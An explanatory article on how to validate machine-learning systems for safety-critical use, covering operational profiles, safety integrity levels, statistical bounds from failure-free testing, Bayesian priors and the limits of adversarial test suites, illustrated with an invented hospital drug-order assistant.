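# Validating AI systems for safety-critical use: adversarial test suites, error rates and independent certification

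## What a safety claim says and how it is tested

A safety-critical system is one whose failure can injure or kill people, such as a reactor's shutdown circuit, an airliner's flight controls or a pump that doses a drug. Engineers have built such systems around ordinary software for decades and have developed ways of arguing that a given system is safe enough. Developers now want to use machine learning in these systems, with programs that get their behaviour from training on data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. The people who would rely on such a system need to know how often it will go wrong. The developer often has a test suite instead, which is a collection of cases with known right answers, and may have made those cases hard on purpose.

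In an invented example, a hospital installs an AI assistant that reads every drug order before the pharmacy fills it and either clears or stops the order. The assistant fails if it clears an order that would harm the patient or stops one the patient needs. Before the sale, the developer wrote 1,000 test orders meant to make the assistant fail, with doses ten times too high, drugs with near-identical names, and combinations that harm only patients with weak kidneys. The assistant passed all 1,000. The developer now wants to claim that the assistant is safe for this hospital and will make almost no errors on its 200,000 real orders a year.

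Whether the 1,000 passes support that claim depends on a few distinctions, most of them older than machine learning.

### Demands, error rates and conditions of use

A demand is one occasion on which the system has to act, such as an order the hospital assistant has to check or an obstacle a self-driving car has to detect. The error rate is the probability that the system fails on a demand in real use. For systems that act continuously, engineers count failures per hour or per mile instead. *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* (Littlewood, 2000) gives an example of each measure. The protection software at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, had to fail on no more than one demand in 1,000. For flight control, the requirement might be no more than one failure in a billion flight hours.

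Probability may look out of place here, since a program that fails on an input will generally fail on it again every time until someone removes the fault. Littlewood's answer is that the uncertainty lies in when such an input will next turn up. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, make this exact. Let d stand for any input the system could receive, let p(d) be the share of real use that d makes up, and let f(d) be 1 if the system gets d wrong and 0 if it gets d right. Then

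error rate = Σ p(d) · f(d), summed over all possible inputs,

which is the total share of real use that falls on inputs the system gets wrong. Some AI systems answer the same input differently from one run to the next. For them f(d) becomes a probability between 0 and 1, and the formula still holds.

The shares p(d) together form the operational profile, which describes how often each kind of demand occurs in real use. The profile depends on the hospital and its patients. Suppose the assistant errs on every order for one kidney drug and on nothing else. At a general hospital where that drug accounts for one order in 1,000, the assistant's error rate is one in 1,000. At a kidney clinic where the drug accounts for one order in 50, its error rate is twenty times as high. Littlewood therefore insists that a reliability figure describes a product in a particular environment, and in 2000 he saw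 no way to test a program in one environment and predict its reliability in another.

The operational design domain, a term from automated driving, is the stated set of conditions under which the system is meant to work. For the hospital assistant, these might be adult in-patients, orders typed in English, and drugs on the hospital's own list. The profile describes how use is distributed within the domain. A developer can list only the conditions it believes matter, and it may be wrong. Ladkin and Littlewood recount a case in which a developer assured the assessors that its software did not depend on GPS signals. The assessors switched on a GPS jammer, and the software soon stopped working as intended.

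### Two kinds of test, and who marks them

A representative test is a case drawn at random according to the operational profile. The hospital could draw 1,000 of them by lottery from last year's orders. An adversarial test is a case chosen because the tester expects the system to fail on it. Representative tests show how often the system fails, while adversarial tests show whether a determined person can find a failure. All 1,000 of the developer's tests are adversarial, so they are useful but don't measure the error rate. Even if the system passed 1,000 random orders, the upper limit on its error rate would still be well above zero.

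Littlewood requires test cases to be statistically representative of use before anyone predicts reliability from them. Ladkin and Littlewood go further and ask for a distribution of inputs identical to that of future use. In their example, a particular combination of inputs switches critical software into a maintenance mode, in which it no longer does its normal job. The maker's operating records contain no such episodes, because nobody thinks of maintenance as use. A new customer's equipment occasionally produces that combination, and the software fails each time, although the two input distributions differ at only a single point. Hardly anyone can meet this condition if it is taken literally, and they admit that they cannot see how anyone would demonstrate it for an operating system. The hospital is better placed because it can sample its own orders, but next year's orders will include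 drugs that last year's did not.

Every test also needs a test oracle, the person, rule or other model that decides whether an output was right. Ladkin and Littlewood's statistics hold only if the people running the test detect every failure, including those hidden by another fault. This is manageable for a relief valve, which either opens or does not, but harder for a drug order, because two pharmacists can disagree about whether it is right. If the developer supplies both the questions and the answers, a mistaken belief among its staff about how two drugs interact may shape both the training data and the answer key. The assistant would then pass the test by repeating the mistake.

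### Built to specification, or fit for use

Verification is checking that a system meets its specification. Validation is checking that it is fit for its use. The two come apart whenever the specification is wrong. If the assistant's specification lists dose limits for adults only, the assistant may enforce every limit without fail and still be dangerous on a ward that admits children. It would pass verification and fail validation. (Machine-learning developers also speak of a "validation set", by which they mean data held back for tuning a model during development. That is a separate use of the word.)

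Littlewood points out that a program mathematically proved to match its specification can still fail if the specification misses what the engineers needed. Britain's workplace-safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), studied 34 incidents involving control systems in chemical plants and machinery. It found that the primary cause lay in the specification in 44% of them and in design and implementation in 15%, according to the International Electrotechnical Commission's overview of functional safety (IEC, 2022). The sample is small and none of the figures concerns AI, but they are a reason to ask how the correct answers in any test suite were determined.

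### The reliability figures in use

IEC 61508 is a general standard for safety systems that contain electrical, electronic or programmable parts. It centres on the safety function, one specified protective action, such as opening a valve within two seconds when the pressure passes a set limit. Engineers work out how much risk the function has to remove and assign it a safety integrity level (SIL), one of four grades of required reliability. O'Sullivan's article for Engineers Ireland, *Safety integrity levels*, lists the reliability band for each level, and Ladkin and Littlewood give the same upper limits from the standard's 2010 edition.

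| Level | Probability of failure per demand | Probability of failure per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The per-demand column translates directly into a reduction in risk. In the IEC's own illustration, a hazard would kill one person about every ten years without protection. A SIL 1 function that cuts the risk by a factor of 80 reduces that to one death in about 800 years. In the per-hour column, the upper limit for SIL 4 is one failure in 100 million hours, or about 11,400 years of continuous running.

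Which column applies depends on how often the function has to act. HSE uses the per-demand figures for functions needed no more than once a year and the per-hour figures for those needed more often. The hospital assistant, with its 200,000 orders, therefore falls under the per-hour column. Its hourly failure rate is its error rate per order multiplied by the number of orders in an hour, so a given grade permits fewer errors per order in a busier hospital. The IEC includes medical devices, and decision-support tools whose wrong results affect safety, among the typical systems to which the standard can apply, but the legal requirements for such products are a separate question.

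HSE also says that engineers typically assume an operator in a well-designed plant will fail to take the correct action on one demand in ten, and that one in 100 is about the best they can claim. These numbers come from control rooms and may not carry over to a pharmacy, but they are a reason for caution about any argument that a human will catch what the machine misses.

The IEC treats a safety integrity level (SIL) as a property of a safety function, although salespeople and engineers speak of a "SIL 3 controller". HSE warns that using a certified component does not remove the need to confirm the function as a whole. Ladkin and Littlewood observe that the standard sets a reliability figure for the function but does not require anyone to demonstrate that the software inside it meets that figure. The standard recommends development methods instead. They argue that the requirement still applies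 to the software, and they know of very few cases in which a developer has shown assessors that its software meets it.

The best-known figure comes from civil aviation. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US aviation regulator on one accepted way of complying with its rules, grades failure conditions by their effects. A catastrophic condition is one that would kill two or more people, usually with the loss of the aircraft. Its average probability has to be on the order of one in a billion per flight hour or less. A single aircraft would have to fly continuously for about 114,000 years to accumulate a billion hours.

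The one-in-a-billion figure goes back to the certification of Concorde. In the 1960s the British aviation authority put severe accidents at roughly one per million flight hours and guessed that a tenth of them came from the design of aircraft systems, which left an allowance of one in ten million for all system failures together. It was impractical to analyse every hazard and add up the total, so the authority assumed that an aircraft has no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share, or one in a billion. The figure therefore applies to each failure condition separately, and the FAA states that it is not a target for the accident rate. A design must also ensure that no single failure, however improbable, can lead to catastrophe, and a calculated one in a billion does not count if experience indicates that the failure can happen.

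Engineers usually calculate a failure rate as low as one per billion flight hours, rather than measuring it in flight, by combining the failure rates of components that they have reason to think fail independently. Software does not fit that calculation well. Littlewood reports that the committee behind DO-178B, the 1992 aviation software guidance, looked for a way to estimate the probability of remaining software errors, found none it could trust to the level required, and set no numerical target. Aviation relies instead on strict control of how developers specify, write and check the code. Littlewood accepts that this discipline is necessary but finds no evidence that it is sufficient.

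### Why machine learning strains established practice

That discipline depends on tracing. *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation*, in the trade magazine Military & Aerospace Electronics, describes how engineers must connect each function of the software to a documented requirement and show by testing that the software meets it. With conventional code, a reviewer can point to the lines that enforce the maximum dose for a child. A trained model consists of numerical weights, often billions of them, and as a rule nobody can identify the ones that correspond to a requirement such as "never clear a tenfold overdose". The reviewer therefore has very little evidence beyond the test results that the model meets the requirement.

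Trained models are also harder to repair than ordinary software. Even in ordinary software, a fix can introduce a new fault, and Littlewood notes that there is no limit to how much worse a bad fix could make the program. He recommends treating a fixed program as a new one and counting only the failure-free running since the fix. There is more reason to do this with a trained model. Retraining the assistant on an order it got wrong also changes the weights that determine its answers to other orders, and the developer has no list of which answers changed. The 1,000 passes were then recorded on a model that the hospital no longer uses. The developer could instead put a handwritten rule in front of the model, but that would handle only the one order and leave the model's weakness in place.

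Some errors remain after all the work, in ordinary software as well as in trained models. Littlewood reprints data that Adams published in 1984 on large IBM systems, in which about a third of the faults were so rare that each would appear roughly once in 5,000 years of running. But the maker of a conventional program can aim for no faults and, if the program is simple enough, can try to prove it has none. Littlewood considers this feasible for the plain hard-wired backup system at Sizewell B. A trained model extends patterns from a finite set of examples to new cases, and nobody who trains one to check drug orders expects it to be right every time. The useful questions are how often it errs, on which orders, and whether anything catches the error before it reaches a patient.

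Established practice for software relies on evidence of a controlled and traceable development process. That evidence is weakest for machine learning, so the safety argument has to rely more on measurement. But the aviation committee gave up on measuring very low error rates.

### Who judges the evidence

An assessor judges whether the evidence is good enough. In first-party assessment, the developer judges its own system. In second-party assessment, the customer judges it, for example when the hospital runs the assistant on its own past orders before signing the contract. In third-party assessment, an independent body that neither made the system nor intends to use it is the judge. Certification is an assessor's formal statement that a system meets stated requirements, and its value depends on the requirements as much as on the assessor. The hospital in the example has only first-party evidence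 so far, because the developer picked the 1,000 orders, wrote the answers and did the marking.

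## What a run of tests without failure proves about an error rate

Suppose the hospital had drawn its 1,000 test orders at random from the orders it will actually receive, the results were independent of one another, and a faultless oracle had marked them all. If the assistant passed all 1,000, the hospital could calculate how high the assistant's error rate might still be. The calculation does not apply to the developer's own orders, which were not drawn this way.

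### The arithmetic of a clean run

Let p be the error rate. The assistant gets one random order right with probability 1 − p, and n of them in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The higher the error rate, the less likely a long clean run, so a tester who sees one can discard the high rates. By convention, the tester discards every rate at which a clean run of that length would have had less than a 5% chance. The rate on the border satisfies

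(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n · ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, and so

p ≈ 3 / n.

This p is the upper confidence bound, the highest error rate that the results do not rule out at 95% confidence. For 1,000 tests without failure it is 0.3%, or about 600 wrong orders out of 200,000 a year. The assistant may well be better than that, but the hospital cannot tell from this test. An assistant that gets one order in 1,000 wrong, or 200 a year, would pass all 1,000 tests about 37% of the time.

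The 95% means that if the assistant's error rate were 0.3% or more, a test like this would turn up at least one failure at least 95 times in 100. People often misread it as a 95% probability that this particular assistant's error rate is below 0.3%. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) stresses that these are different statements. The second requires first saying how likely the various error rates seemed before the test.

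The same formula gives the number of failure-free random tests needed for any target. The last column is the time this hospital would take to receive that many orders.

| Error rate to demonstrate | Tests needed, no failures | Tests needed, one failure | Time to receive the orders for a clean run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 | under a week |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,000 | 8 weeks |
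| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 470,000 | 18 months |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 4.7 billion | 15,000 years |

The one-failure column comes from the probability of seeing at most one failure, (1 − p)ⁿ + np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹. Setting this to 0.05 gives n ≈ 4.7/p, so allowing one failure makes the test more than 50% longer than a test that allows none. The tester has to choose the number of tests beforehand. Someone who plans 3,000 tests, sees a failure and carries on to 4,700 gives a bad system two chances to pass. A system with an error rate of exactly one in 1,000 would then pass nearly 8% of the time, instead of 5%.

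Higher confidence also requires more tests. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues) gives 4,602 failure-free demands for a rate of one in 1,000 at 99% confidence. An advisory annex to IEC 61508, reproduced in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022), uses the same arithmetic. At 95% confidence, it gives 300 failure-free demands for SIL 1 and 300,000 for SIL 4, enough in each case to support the lowest failure rate in the level's band.

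### When 1,000 tests count for fewer

Developers seldom write 1,000 test orders one at a time. A developer might write 50 templates, each pairing a patient's condition with a dangerous prescription, and have a program fill each one with 20 different names, ages and doses. If the assistant catches or misses a dangerous pairing regardless of those details, all 20 variants pass or fail together, and the hospital has only 50 independent results. Solving (1 − p)⁵⁰ = 0.05 then gives an upper bound on the error rate of about 5.8%, or 11,600 wrong orders a year.

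Real variants usually fall somewhere in between. For example, an odd dose might make the assistant fail on three of the 20. The bound then lies between 0.3% and 5.8%, but a run without failures can't show where. A tester has to see some variants fail to learn how strongly results within a template are correlated. Until then, it is safer to count templates rather than variants.

Results can also depend on one another through time. Daniels and Tudor describe a program with a counter that runs up to 65,535 and then wraps round to zero, which makes the program fail. It passes 65,535 runs and then always fails on the next. Another of their programs mishandles 29 February. It could start on 1 March 2016, run for 35,040 hours without a fault, and fail the following day. An assistant with no memory of earlier orders is fairly safe from the counter problem, but one that reads its own earlier notes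 on a patient is not. The leap-year failure is partly a sampling fault, because the test covered four years of use but not 29 February. A tester would have noticed the gap only by suspecting that dates mattered.

The oracle can lower the value of a clean run as well. Suppose it catches only a share s of the assistant's failures and marks the others as correct. The tester then sees failures at the rate s · p, and the clean run limits only that visible rate. So s · p ≤ 3/n, which means

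p ≤ 3 / (s · n).

The tester divides the bound by s, the share of failures the oracle catches. If the pharmacists who mark the 1,000 orders miss one error in five, s is 0.8 and the bound rises from 0.3% to about 0.375%, or 750 wrong orders a year. If they miss half, the bound doubles to 0.6%. The hospital can estimate s by adding known errors to the orders and counting how many the pharmacists find, provided the planted errors are as hard to spot as real ones. The estimate has its own margin of error, so a careful tester uses the low end of its range.

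Dividing by s, the share of failures the oracle catches, works only if the oracle's misses are spread across all kinds of failure. If the developer's answer key contains the same mistake as the assistant, the oracle misses every failure that mistake causes. For the affected orders s is zero, and no number of tests can put an upper bound on their error rate.

Repairs weaken the evidence from a run of passes the most. Suppose the assistant failed 40 of the 1,000 orders at first, and the developer retrained it until it passed them all. The 1,000 passes are then no evidence of the error rate on other orders, because the developer would have kept retraining until the assistant passed these ones. The count has to restart from zero, as Littlewood advised for any repaired program, with new orders drawn after the last change. Even Daniels and Tudor, who reject most of the statistics in this field,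 insist on this. They compare a program that failed ten times in 10,000 hours and was fixed each time with one that ran for 10,000 hours without failing. Neither has any known defects left, but they would expect more failures only from the first.

Testing each version on new orders does not make a run without failure reliable evidence if the developer can try as often as it likes. Suppose each new version has an error rate of 0.3% and is tested on 1,000 new orders. Each version has a 5% chance of passing without an error, so after 14 versions it is more likely than not that at least one has passed. An assessor who hears only about the passing version will think the bound is 0.3% at 95% confidence, because the failed attempts are missing from the evidence.

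### Rates that no test can reach

The aviation requirement in the last row of the table is less extreme than it looks. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, cite an estimate that one catastrophic failure per billion hours gives about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. The system that must meet this requirement is one of many on board.

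In 1993 Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, worked out what it would take to demonstrate reliability of this order by testing. Both worked at NASA's Langley Research Center. They took a system that may fail with a probability of one in a billion during a ten-hour flight. If its failure rate is constant, it will run for an average of 10 billion hours before it fails. Testing several copies side by side shortens the expected wait for the first failure in proportion:

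| Copies on test | Expected wait in hours | In years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 billion | 1,141,550 |
| 10 | 1 billion | 114,155 |
| 100 | 100 million | 11,415 |
| 10,000 | 1 million | 114 |

Such systems are expensive, and Butler and Finelli note that testers can rarely afford more than ten copies. A test that ends at the first failure is also the weakest possible. To distinguish this system from one ten times worse, with a 5% risk of rejecting the good system and a 1% risk of accepting the bad one, a tester would have to wait for three failures, which would take 342 years with 10,000 copies.

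A reliability-growth model is a curve fitted to the times between successive failures as programmers remove faults one by one. It predicts the failure rate of the version after the last fix, without long testing of that version. Butler and Finelli tried this on published data from six programs and found that reaching the required rate would still take many years of testing. In one program, the probability of failure per input fell from 98% after the first fix to under 0.08% after the sixth. The logarithm of the rate fell along a rough line, which they generously assumed would continue indefinitely. For a system that handles ten inputs a second, the line reaches the required rate after 23 fixes, but the 23rd bug is so rare that finding it would take about 340,000 years of running. Across the six programs, finding the last bug alone would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years. For a system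 with one input a minute, tested a thousand times faster than real time, the same calculation gave 19 to 66 years.

Littlewood and Strigini found the same diminishing returns in test data from a command and control system. After 40 failures, total test time was 22 times the estimated mean time to the next failure. After 130 failures, it was 70 times the estimate at that point. The faults that cause frequent failures are found and fixed early, so each later fix takes longer to reach and improves the program less. Reliability models can be accurate and still be useless for claims of extremely low failure rates, because the failure data contain too little information.

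Another possible way around long tests is to have three teams write the program separately and let the versions vote, much as hardware engineers rely on parts that fail independently. Butler and Finelli argue that somebody would have to show that the versions also fail independently. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours. If they fail independently, two will fail together about once in 10 billion hours. But if they actually fail together once in 10 million hours, because all the teams mishandled the same hard case, a tester could watch for 100 years and probably see no joint failure. The assumption of independence has done badly at failure rates high enough to measure. Knight and Leveson, in an experiment that Butler and Finelli describe, ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more joint failures than independence predicts.

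The same arithmetic applies to self-driving cars at a lower level. The RAND Corporation's *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) estimates how far such cars would have to drive to show how their safety compares with that of human drivers. According to Zhao and colleagues, the study put the American death rate in 2013 at 1.09 per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles, the distance the cars would have to drive without a single death to show at 95% confidence that they are no worse. Even excellent cars will have some deaths, though. The study estimated that showing a 20% improvement on human drivers would take nearly 5 billion miles, over which Zhao and colleagues would expect about 43 deaths at the improved rate. When they wrote, Waymo had driven a little over 20 million autonomous miles on public roads, though fleets have driven far more since.

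Many systems have much less strict requirements than an airliner or a car. Ashmore (2014), of Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, argued in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that much embedded software is small enough to test millions of times. His team ran 320 tests a second on each processor core against a control algorithm already in service. At that speed, a 32-core machine would take less than eight minutes to run the 4.6 million failure-free tests needed to show a failure rate below one in a million with 99% confidence. Bishop and colleagues report that after regulators had licensed Sizewell B, engineers ran extensive representative tests on its protection software, which supported the claim of one failure in 1,000 demands with high confidence.

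Ashmore's machine spent nearly all its time on the oracle. Without it, each core could have run about a million cases a second. His oracle was an executable specification, and a hospital has nothing like that for drug orders. If a pharmacist needs two minutes to mark each order, the 300,000 tests in the third row of the table would take 10,000 hours to mark. Looking back after 20 years, Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accepted that fast computers had made very long tests feasible, but thought doubts about the test equipment and the oracle now set the limit. They also complained that readers kept crediting them with a fixed ceiling of one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands, which they had never proposed. The limit depends on the system, the evidence someone can collect about it, and how much testing the developer can pay for.

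### Whether software has a failure probability at all

Littlewood and Strigini say that some practitioners they respect consider it infeasible to establish a probability for design faults, and regard the demand for one as a waste of resources and "a dangerous temptation for self-delusion". These engineers want better development practices without numbers attached. Others accept the arithmetic but draw the opposite conclusion from the one Littlewood and Strigini intended. They say the aviation committee was right to certify software without demonstrating a failure rate of one in a billion, because nobody can demonstrate it.

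Littlewood and Strigini reply that probability is the natural way to express the dispute itself. To claim that one set of practices gives better assurance than another is to claim that systems built with it will have fewer accidents, which is a claim about frequencies. Littlewood and Strigini consider it a benefit of the calculation if it shows that people have little reason to be confident in a new flight-control system.

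Daniels and Tudor put the practitioners' side in print. Their target is the assumption that a program has the same chance of success every time it runs, and the counter and leap-year programs are two of their examples. They add that running a million copies for an hour each is no evidence that one copy will run for two hours. They allow that the assumption may hold for something like a simple interlock with no memory, and for other software they prefer formal proof. (Tudor's company sells a proof tool, and one of the trials they cite in favour of proof tested it.)

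Their examples are good reasons to distrust a particular clean run, but the program still fails on some share of the demands it meets in the hospital, and p is that share. The practitioners are right that a figure like 0.3% looks more solid than the assumptions behind it, so a tester who reports the bound should also report the number of templates, the quality of the oracle and the history of repairs.

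### Adding what people knew before the test

The 3/n bound depends only on the test results, so it is the same for a carefully engineered system with a simple backup as for one built in a weekend. With Bayesian statistics, the assessor can also take into account other evidence, such as how the system was built. Before the test, the assessor assigns a probability to every possible error rate, and these probabilities together are called the prior. After the test, the assessor multiplies each probability by the chance of the observed result at that error rate, then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one. Tests without failure move probability from high error rates towards low ones.

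Littlewood and Strigini calculated in 1993 that, under their way of representing an assessor's initial ignorance, a program that has run for t hours without failing has an even chance of running for another t hours. An even chance of a billion more failure-free hours therefore requires a billion hours of testing without failure. In another of their examples, an assessor who sees 1,000 failure-free hours can conclude that the program has an even chance of surviving a million only if the assessor gave it nearly an even chance of doing so before the test began.

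So nearly all the confidence has to come from the prior, and few people can state a complete one. An engineer might be willing to say "I am 90% sure the error rate is below one in 10,000", but not know how to spread that 90% over the rates below one in 10,000. Statisticians usually fill the gap with a curve chosen for convenience, not because anyone believes it is right. Zhao and colleagues warn that when the test contains no failures, the answer can depend heavily on the shape of that curve.

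In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only a partial belief that he or she can defend, rather than a full prior distribution. Infinitely many priors fit that belief, and the mathematician finds the one that gives the worst conclusion after the test. If the claim holds under that prior, it holds under every other prior that fits the belief.

Bishop and colleagues worked through a simple case in 2011. An expert is 99% confident that a system fails on no more than one demand in 2,000 and states no other belief about its failure rate. Before any testing, the most pessimistic prior consistent with that belief puts 99% probability on a failure rate of exactly one in 2,000 and 1% on a system that fails every time. The expert must then assume a failure probability of just over 1% for the next demand, nearly all of it due to the 1% doubt. A few demands without failure rule out a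 system that always fails, so the most pessimistic prior now puts the 1% on a failure rate low enough for the system to have plausibly passed the test. After 50 demands without failure, the failure probability the expert must assume falls to about 0.06%.

Zhao and colleagues extended the method to self-driving cars and to tests that contain failures. They supposed that the engineers aim for a death rate ε that is 100 times lower than the human rate p, and have a prior confidence θ that they have achieved it. They wanted 95% confidence that the car is at least as safe as a human driver. For a run without deaths, the worst prior has only two points. It puts the favourable belief θ at ε, the worst rate that still counts as meeting the goal. The doubt, 1 − θ, goes right at the edge of p. A much more dangerous car would soon give itself away on the road, and a car only just on the wrong side of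 the line is the hardest to catch. After n miles without a death, the assessor's confidence is

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ].

Setting this to 0.95 and solving for n gives, to a very close approximation,

n = ln[19(1 − θ)/θ] / (p − ε).

With a prior confidence θ of 90%, the car needs 69 million miles without a death, about a quarter of RAND's 275 million. With θ at 10%, it needs 476 million. The formula requires the same mileage as RAND's figure when θ is about 49%. At 95% it requires zero miles, because the engineers already have the required confidence before testing starts.

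The difficulty now lies in the prior belief, because someone has to justify being 90% sure, before any road testing, that a car is 100 times safer than a human driver. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a simple safety system, separate from the machine learning and verifiable by ordinary methods, could support such a belief. The assessor would look at how many similar systems, verified in the same way, had turned out to be free of dangerous faults. They concede that more research is needed to find strong enough support for the levels of safety people want from self-driving cars. However many miles the car drives without failure, the assessor can never claim a rate better than ε, the rate in the prior belief, because the worst-case prior gives no probability to lower rates.

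Under this method, a single failure greatly increases the mileage required. For a target of 4.12 deaths per billion miles and one death during the test, an assessor who begins with a flat prior, which treats all rates as equally likely, needs 1.15 billion miles. The conservative assessor with θ at 90% needs 3.88 billion. Zhao and colleagues assumed that no car can do better than one death in 10¹⁵ miles, because tyres and engines fail too. After a death, the worst-case prior moves the favourable 90% down to that floor, where a death is extremely unlikely, so the death counts heavily in favour of the dangerous alternative. The required mileage therefore depends on the floor, which hardly matters when there are no deaths. With 43 deaths and a target 20% better than human drivers, the conservative figure is 79 billion miles, compared with RAND's 5 billion.

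The method can also relax the rule that testing starts again from zero when a system changes. Suppose version A has driven its 69 million miles without a death and the developer releases version B. If the assessor is certain that B is no worse than A, B needs no further miles. If the assessor is 99% confident, B needs about 19 million miles. At 80% confidence it needs about 170 million, more than A needed, because the assessor's belief about A's safety system applies to B only through the claim that B is no worse.

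The same logic applies to the hospital, with smaller numbers. If it is already 90% confident that the assistant errs on no more than one order in 10,000, it needs about 830 random orders without an error, instead of 3,000, to claim a rate of no more than one in 1,000. If it is only 10% confident, it needs about 5,700. Whenever the developer sends a retrained model, the hospital has to decide how confident it is that the new model is no worse than the old one.

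## Why adversarial tests do not measure an error rate, and what they do show

The hospital can't use the developer's 1,000 adversarial orders in the 3/n formula, but it can still learn something from them if it first divides its own orders into kinds.

### The error rate as a weighted sum

If the possible inputs fall into kinds that do not overlap, the formula for the error rate becomes

error rate = Σ wₖ · eₖ, summed over all kinds k,

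where the weight wₖ is the share of real demands that belong to kind k and eₖ is the error rate on that kind. A test suite can measure the rates eₖ for the kinds it contains, but its overall score combines them in whatever proportions the tester happened to choose.

Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, gives an example of how the choice of test cases changes the measured accuracy. A company promises a German customer that its program for telling dogs from cats in photographs will be right 90% of the time. The program is right on 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. The customer hires two experienced testers, who each choose 1,000 pictures. One chooses 900 cats and 100 dogs and measures 94%, and the other chooses 100 cats and 900 dogs and measures 86%. The first would confirm the promise and the second would reject it, although both marked every picture correctly.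 Germany has about three dogs for every four cats, so 1,000 random photographs would show about 571 cats and 429 dogs, and the program would get 90.7% of them right. Either tester could have reached that figure by weighting the separate results for cats and dogs by the real proportions.

The correction works only because both testers had some of each animal and could look up the weights. A tester with 1,000 cats would have measured 95% and had no result for dogs to put into the sum. The pictures within each kind also have to resemble the real ones, because a program may do worse on black dogs than on yellow ones. Wiesbrock's rule is to keep splitting the kinds until the system is about equally likely to fail on any case within a kind. He concedes that hardly anyone has the resources to do this systematically, and argues that rough weights are still better than none.

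For the hospital, suppose that hard orders make up 2% of the total, or 4,000 a year, and that the 1,000 tests were a random sample of them. This assumption is generous, since the developer made its orders up. If the assistant failed 50 of the tests, its error rate on hard orders would be about 5%, or about 200 wrong hard orders a year, though with sampling error the true figure could be as high as 250. If it failed none, the 3/n bound would apply only to hard orders and would put the errors on them at no more than 12 a year.

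The other 196,000 orders have a weight of 0.98 and an error rate that nobody has measured. If the assistant gets one ordinary order in 1,000 wrong, the hospital will have 196 more errors a year. If it gets one in 100 wrong, there will be 1,960. Either rate is possible whether the assistant gets every hard order right or fails 50 of them.

The hospital could add 1,000 random ordinary orders to the 1,000 hard ones. If the assistant passed all 2,000, the upper bound on its overall error rate would be 0.294%, barely lower than the 0.3% from 1,000 orders drawn at random from all orders. If the hospital instead drew all 2,000 at random from the whole year's orders and the assistant passed them all, the upper bound would be 0.15%, or 300 errors a year. But a random sample of that size would include only about 40 hard orders, and the 300 errors it cannot rule out could all be on hard orders. If a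 mistake on a hard order is more likely to kill a patient, the hospital should set a separate limit for hard orders and test them separately.

### Why success on hard cases does not carry over to easy ones

An assistant that catches every trap may still get a routine prescription wrong. With a human pharmacist, it is a fair guess that someone who recognises a rare interaction can also handle routine prescriptions, because they have usually learned the common doses first. A model does not have to learn in that sequence. Training adjusts its weights to fit many examples at once, and how well it does on one kind of prescription depends on the examples it had of that kind and how it generalises from them.

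All of the developer's traps are dangerous orders, so the right answer is always to stop them. An assistant that stopped every order would pass all 1,000 tests and delay every patient's medicine. No developer would sell that assistant, but retraining a model on the traps it missed pushes it toward stopping safe orders too, and a suite made only of dangerous orders can't measure how often it does so.

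*Operation is the hardest teacher* (Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo, 2021) reports how often image classifiers were wrong at each level of confidence, the score a network gives its own answer. One network, which read handwritten digits, was right 99% of the time and rarely erred when its confidence was above 0.7. Another, which sorted small photographs into 100 classes, was right 70% of the time and often erred even when its confidence was high. Guerriero and colleagues suggest that the test photographs may have differed from the training ones. Confidence is only a stand-in for difficulty, and the findings may not carry over to networks that read drug orders. But the second network's result counts against assuming that errors are confined to cases that look hard.

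Passing hard cases does imply passing easier ones when difficulty runs along a single scale and the system can respond to it in only one direction. A bridge that carries 40 tonnes will carry 10. If a handwritten dose limit stops an order just over the limit, it will also stop a tenfold overdose. Engineers can also build some trained models so that the risk score never falls as the dose rises, which makes the inference valid for doses but not for drug names. Without such a structure, the hospital could check the inference only by testing a random sample of ordinary orders, and it would then no longer need the inference.

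### What an adversarial suite does establish

An adversarial suite can show that a failure exists. If the requirement is absolute, such as "never clear a tenfold overdose", one cleared overdose shows that the system does not meet it. A single failure proves very little when the requirement is a maximum error rate. Wiesbrock points out that a customer may be satisfied with a classifier that is wrong once in 10,000 cases, and that testers can probably always find a counterexample if they look for one.

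An adversarial test suite can also measure the error rate within a defined class, if an outsider could apply the definition and the tests are a random sample of the class. For example, a pharmacy can list last year's orders for patients with weak kidneys and draw a random sample from the list. It can't do this for "orders our staff thought would be tricky", because there is no list of those orders.

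If people will try to defeat the system, the useful result is how often a specified attack succeeds with a specified amount of effort. Suppose a tester takes 1,000 dangerous orders and rewords each one up to ten times until the assistant clears it. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of working, about 96 orders will get through. With up to 100 attempts per order, about 630 will. A report that 9.6% of attacks succeeded therefore can't be interpreted without the number of attempts. An employee who is stealing opioids would choose which orders to send, so the hospital's usual mix of orders doesn't predict how often the assistant would face them. Even if an attack fails, a better one could succeed, and the test gives no upper bound on how often.

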